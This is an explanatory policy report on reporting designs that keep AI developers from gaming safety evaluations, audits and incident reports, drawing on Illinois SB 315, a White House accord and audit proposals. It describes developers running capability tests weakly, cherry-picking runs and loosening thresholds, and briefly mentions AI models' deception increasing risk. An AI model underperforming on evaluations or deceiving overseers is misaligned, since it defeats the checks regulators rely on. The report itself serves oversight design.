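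There are too few AI developers for an experiment on Gujarat's scale. If a regulator assigned five companies to one auditing system and five to another, any realistic effect would be hard to distinguish from the differences between the companies. Since each developer runs many tests on every model, the regulator could instead randomly choose which of each developer's tests to repeat. That would measure how accurate the reports are, but to find out whether accurate reports make developers more careful, the regulator would also have to act on what it found.

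## Which reporting designs resist gaming

Nine reporting designs can help a regulator get honest figures. Each either takes decisions away from the reporting firm or leaves them with the firm and makes abuse easier to spot. The strongest evidence for them comes from factories and city governments, so applying them to AI developers involves a fair amount of guesswork.

### Raw inputs, fixed boundaries and paired metrics

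The EU's data centre database collects raw readings, so operators don't control the formula. This costs little where the meters already exist. An operator can still falsify a reading, but it may then contradict the others. Nobody could have noticed the mismatch in Malta's figures from power usage effectiveness (PUE) alone.

For an AI benchmark, the raw inputs are the prompts, the model's answers and the grades. An outsider who has them can regrade the answers, leave out faulty questions and calculate the margin of error. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes a small step towards this by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". However, these are still summaries written by the developers rather than the raw inputs.

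When a rule fixes what must be reported, the firm can't choose what counts. Some of the best evidence for this comes from US data breach reporting laws. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 analysis by Kesari, which found that mandatory reports to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because states that tighten their laws may differ from the rest in other ways.

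An equivalent rule for AI developers could specify whether they test a model with its safeguards on or off, and how many attempts it gets at each question. The main drawback is that a fixed boundary goes out of date, as the threshold of 10^26 operations seems to be doing.

Requiring a firm to report paired metrics stops it from publishing only the favourable side of a trade-off, such as the one between energy and water use in Belgium's data centres. For an AI model's safety filter, the natural pair is the share of dangerous requests it blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake, since a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

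Dangerous-capability tests could also be paired with ordinary tests. For example, a model might score 40% on a biological weapons test and, in the same set-up, 55% on an ordinary science test for which the developer reported 85% at launch. The gap between 55% and 85% would suggest that the set-up was too weak to show what the model can do. A developer could get round this by prompting carefully on the ordinary questions and carelessly on the dangerous ones, so the two sets would have to be mixed together. Nobody seems to have tried this on developers, so the case for it is theoretical.

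### Registering tests and publishing every run

To register a test, a developer writes down the questions, the scoring method, the number of attempts and the score that would count as dangerous, then gives a dated copy to someone else before seeing any results. This prevents the developer from moving the threshold or switching to a more lenient scoring method after a bad score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers, recommends registration by analogy with accepted practice in science, not on evidence from a trial with companies.

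The obvious way for a developer to cheat is to run the test privately and register it only once the result looks safe. An outside body could prevent this by keeping the questions secret until the developer has registered the test. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to promise not to keep test questions or train on them, and suggest that auditors plant marked items that would later reveal such training. However, registering a lenient threshold doesn't make it stricter. Registration also has a scientific drawback, because testers often discover halfway through that a test is badly designed. They should be free to add unplanned tests, as long as they label them as unplanned.

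Publishing every run removes the gain from picking the best of several scores, which the theory predicts and the Chatbot Arena simulations found. In a small example of this working, ARC Prize published GPT-6's scores from both set-ups, so readers could see that the set-up accounted for 37 points.

Developers can exploit the definition of a run by calling an unfavourable result a pilot, or by changing the model slightly and restarting the count. Whoever hosts the test can count attempts more reliably than the developer, so this design works best when an outside body controls access to the questions.

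For dangerous-capability tests, a simpler rule might be enough, under which the developer reports the highest score from any set-up it tried. This makes sense because an attacker can also keep trying. The highest score would overstate the model's average performance, but it would err on the side of caution. Developers would still have a reason not to try very hard, so the rule would need to require a minimum number of attempts.

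### Dated change logs

A change log leaves every decision with the firm but makes the changes visible. It is the least burdensome of the nine designs. Following California, SB 315 gives developers 30 days to publish a changed framework and a justification.

The evidence for change logs is observational and comes from cases such as Apple's self-driving car report and Anthropic's reworded biology threshold. In both cases the firm cooperated. A firm can easily defeat a log by giving a vague reason for a change, or by changing a test procedure that the framework never mentions.

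The most useful addition would be an overlap period in which firms report results under both the old and new definitions. A data centre operator with the right meters would only have to calculate both figures. An AI developer might have to run an expensive test twice, but one overlap for each changed threshold seems reasonable.

### Automatic measurement and random inspection

Automatic measurement means the firm does not take the readings itself. China's air monitors are strong observational evidence that this design resists gaming when the metric is a physical quantity, such as a data centre's IT energy.

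Software can record which version of an AI model a company is running and when it changes, which outside evaluators now struggle to tell. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swap in weaker versions of a model under heavy load without telling anyone, and that updates during a test can invalidate earlier results. One early project, stampr-AI, checks models' public interfaces for changes in their "fingerprints".

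Brundage and colleagues propose combining such monitoring with yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change more slowly, such as governance, and with extra reviews after a new release or serious incident. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, but there is no agreement on how large a change should trigger a new review. The developer would also probably own most of the monitoring software, and automatic logs of what a model did aren't enough to determine whether it was dangerous.

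Random inspection lets firms do their own measuring but makes cheating risky. Suppose a developer runs 30 dangerous-capability tests on a model and distorts the results of three. A regulator that repeats six tests at random has a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. If the developer does the same with three successive models, the chance rises to 88%. These figures assume that repeating a test always exposes a distorted result, which is optimistic because scores depend heavily on how the test is set up.

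The experiments in Gujarat and Norway support inspection of factories, although the Gujarat experiment tested it together with other changes. Inspecting AI developers would require scarce experts and access to models without their safeguards. A developer could also recognise an inspector's account and treat it differently. Inspectors could avoid this by posing as ordinary customers, but testing a company's defences that way may break its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues therefore want legal protection for good-faith testers.

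### Who picks and pays the auditor

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules don't remove the pressure on an auditor who wants the contract renewed. The Act also doesn't expressly bar an audit firm from auditing controls it helped design, although general auditing standards might.

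Illinois adopted none of the four parts of the Gujarat reform, which include random assignment of auditors and central payment. SB 315 already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law. If the legislature allowed it, the state could use the same levy to pay auditors it assigned.

The audit's scope is a separate problem. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audit verifies that a developer follows its own published framework, but does not evaluate the model's capabilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. The text of the Act is slightly broader, because the auditor checks compliance with all of Section 10, which also covers the developer's safety reports and bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. On a literal reading, an auditor who found that a developer had published the lowest of five scores might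 have to object.

However, Section 10 does not require the auditor to judge whether a threshold is strict enough. A developer could set a threshold that no foreseeable model would cross, test against it faithfully and receive a clean audit. The audit also gives developers another reason to be vague, since an auditor can more easily fault a precise promise. NYU Stern's centre accepts that the requirement will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

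The federal approach is looser. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leading AI companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms partly as "police yourselves". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have since promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The promise is voluntary and sets no date for finishing an audit. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum standards for their controls, so they may hire auditors before there are any standards to audit against.

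Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

Brundage and colleagues propose a much more demanding design, in which auditors would see confidential material, choose their own tests and judge a company against industry best practice as well as its own policies. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, removing the advantage that firms gain from silence in Dye's model.

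| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord | January 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks and pays | The developer, but the fee can't depend on the result | The company hires the auditor | Standard terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor; payment model still open |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with the law's framework and disclosure duties | Whether safety controls work | The company's claims and practices, including against best practice |
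| Who qualifies | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Not defined | Accredited auditors, with cooling-off periods between audit and industry jobs |
| Timing | Yearly from 2028 | Hire by 31 December 2026, no date for completion | Regular reviews plus continuous monitoring |

The proposal grades audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say that the top two are not yet feasible. For some time, then, a company could still deceive its auditor even under an ambitious audit programme.

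Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems or might sell audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They therefore have relevant experience and a stake in demand for audits.

CSIS notes that a Michigan bill would also require outside audits, though it is not close to passing. The U.S. House of Representatives' discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

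### What audit reports leave out

An outside audit helps readers only if they can tell how independent it was. *Audit Cards* proposes a standard form for reporting who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they got the job and who reviewed the work. It scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account.

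The reports scored highest on the scope of the tests (1.25 on average) and the methods (1.15). They scored much lower on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and lowest on integrity (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were selected and paid. Twelve of the 20 reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three gave their backgrounds.

The integrity score is partly unfair to developers, because a company that tests its own model doesn't select an outside auditor. But all seven reports from outside bodies, such as METR and the British government's AI institute, also scored zero. The scores measure how much a report disclosed, not how good the evaluation was. Practice may have improved since. In December 2025 several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence.

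SB 315 would fill many of these gaps. Each audit report would have to list the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor would also have to sign it, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that signatures have improved financial audits. But the report wouldn't have to include the two facts a suspicious reader would most want: the auditor's fee and how the developer chose the auditor.

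### Staff reports, near misses and fear of punishment

Employees often know things that are missing from the published figures, such as which tests a company ran but didn't report. The clearest evidence about motive in the Amazon and Meta cases came from a leaked memo and a departing chief scientist. Protecting employees who disclose such information takes away the firm's control over what becomes public, and places little burden on a firm with nothing to hide.

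SB 315 bans retaliation against staff who tell the authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

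The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds models and notices a misleading benchmark score would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Anonymity may also offer little protection when only three people know about a test. No good evidence yet shows how much such laws increase reporting from AI companies.

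Other industries have reported incidents for longer, and Wei and Heim examined nine of them: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because people are reluctant to share useful details with someone who might fine them.

Mandatory reporting suits accountability and severe harm. By one estimate, device manufacturers filed 90% of the reports in the US drug regulator's central database because the law required them to. Such duties need precise definitions. When US rules did not make clear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some gave misleading answers or denied that a problem concerned safety. One later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. The American AI laws leave room for similar arguments because they use the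 test of whether a model's deception "materially increased" a risk, wording that Illinois copied.

Wei and Heim also suggest letting companies file a short report quickly and add details later. Illinois does this by setting a 72-hour deadline and allowing companies to amend their reports.

Near misses are events that could have caused harm but didn't, and they are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that rate, a law that covers only actual harm would exclude more than 99% of the events a developer could learn from.

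People most often recommend the Aviation Safety Reporting System as the model for reporting near misses. The American aviation regulator handed it to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines or pilots. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined it. Confidentiality and a trusted operator are evidently not enough if an industry sees little benefit. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily as airlines, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. The aviation regulator also runs some other schemes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

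A sensible compromise would be to use two channels. Developers would have to report serious harm to a regulator, while staff and companies could report near misses in confidence to a body that can't fine anyone. More near-miss reports might only mean that people trust the channel, so nobody should rank companies by the number they file. Tolerance-based monitoring could cover continuing harms that fit neither channel.

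Omissions are also harder when several kinds of people file reports. The longer version of Wei and Heim's study cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator learns of 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. An AI developer takes less risk in leaving an event out of its report if nobody else can report it.

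### Immature science, secrets and captured auditors

Critics of standard metrics worry that regulators will fix them in place while the science is still changing quickly. NetChoice, a technology industry association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that audits of advanced models have no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods, while companies face penalties of up to $3 million. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

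NYU Stern's centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit is modest because it only checks compliance. This is a good answer to the claim that the duty is impossible, but it implies that the audit won't fix weak thresholds. The audit's narrow scope therefore makes SB 315 more workable but less useful against gaming.

Regulators can set the testing procedure without prescribing the test. They could require companies to register each test, count its runs, preserve the exact model and report both versions after a change. These requirements would still work when the benchmarks change. But readers would still struggle to compare companies that used different tests, and having auditors choose the tests would shift some of the discretion to them.

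Most of the information needed to detect gaming is not very sensitive, because the number of runs, the scores and the threshold rarely reveal how to build anything. If disclosing a test would help attackers or rivals, the developer could keep it secret and register it by publishing a digital fingerprint of the test plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. This would show outsiders that the plan hadn't changed, but they still couldn't judge its quality.

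SB 315 gives the auditor unredacted material, but the developer can require the auditor to review it on the developer's premises, without copying it or taking notes. The public gets a redacted report. State officials also have a right only to a redacted version, although another clause covers cases where they hold the full one. If officials don't receive the full report, the only outsiders who see everything are the auditors the developer hired.

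Capture is therefore the most serious of these objections. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Evaluators need a developer's cooperation to test its next model, which gives them a reason to soften criticism even if the developer isn't paying them. The Korea Times (2026) pointed out that SB 315 neither sets a licence for auditors nor creates a board to discipline bad ones.

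Brundage and colleagues suggest creating an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and paying auditors through insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. They don't choose between these payment models because there is little evidence about which works best. The small size of the field limits all three. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were six AI developers paying equal fees would get about 17% from each.

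Expertise is scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that specialised safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time, and many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. If a regulator assigned auditors at random from a list of four, each developer would soon know all of them. Random assignment would still remove developers' power to dismiss a critical auditor, which is probably its most important effect. Government control has its own risks. Wei and Heim note that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports that would make them look bad.

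### Matching designs to reports

The table rates each match by the best evidence for it, including evidence from other industries where the reports are similar enough. "Experiment" means somebody assigned the design at random.

| Report | Shown by experiment | Supported by observation | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre efficiency | Random inspection; assigned and centrally paid auditors with repeat readings, as one package (both in factories) | Raw readings; paired energy and water figures; automatic meters | Fixed metering points; change logs with a period of overlap; protected staff reporting |
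| Safety frameworks | None | Dated change logs | Registered thresholds; auditors the developer neither chooses nor pays; protected staff reporting |
| Model cards | None | Publication of every run and set-up | Raw answers and grades; paired scores; registered tests; automatic version records; random repeat tests; assigned auditors |
| Incident reports | None | Fixed definitions without loopholes; confidential near-miss reports from staff (successful in aviation, poorly supported in rail) | Automatic logs of what AI agents do; random inspection of those logs; whistleblower protection |
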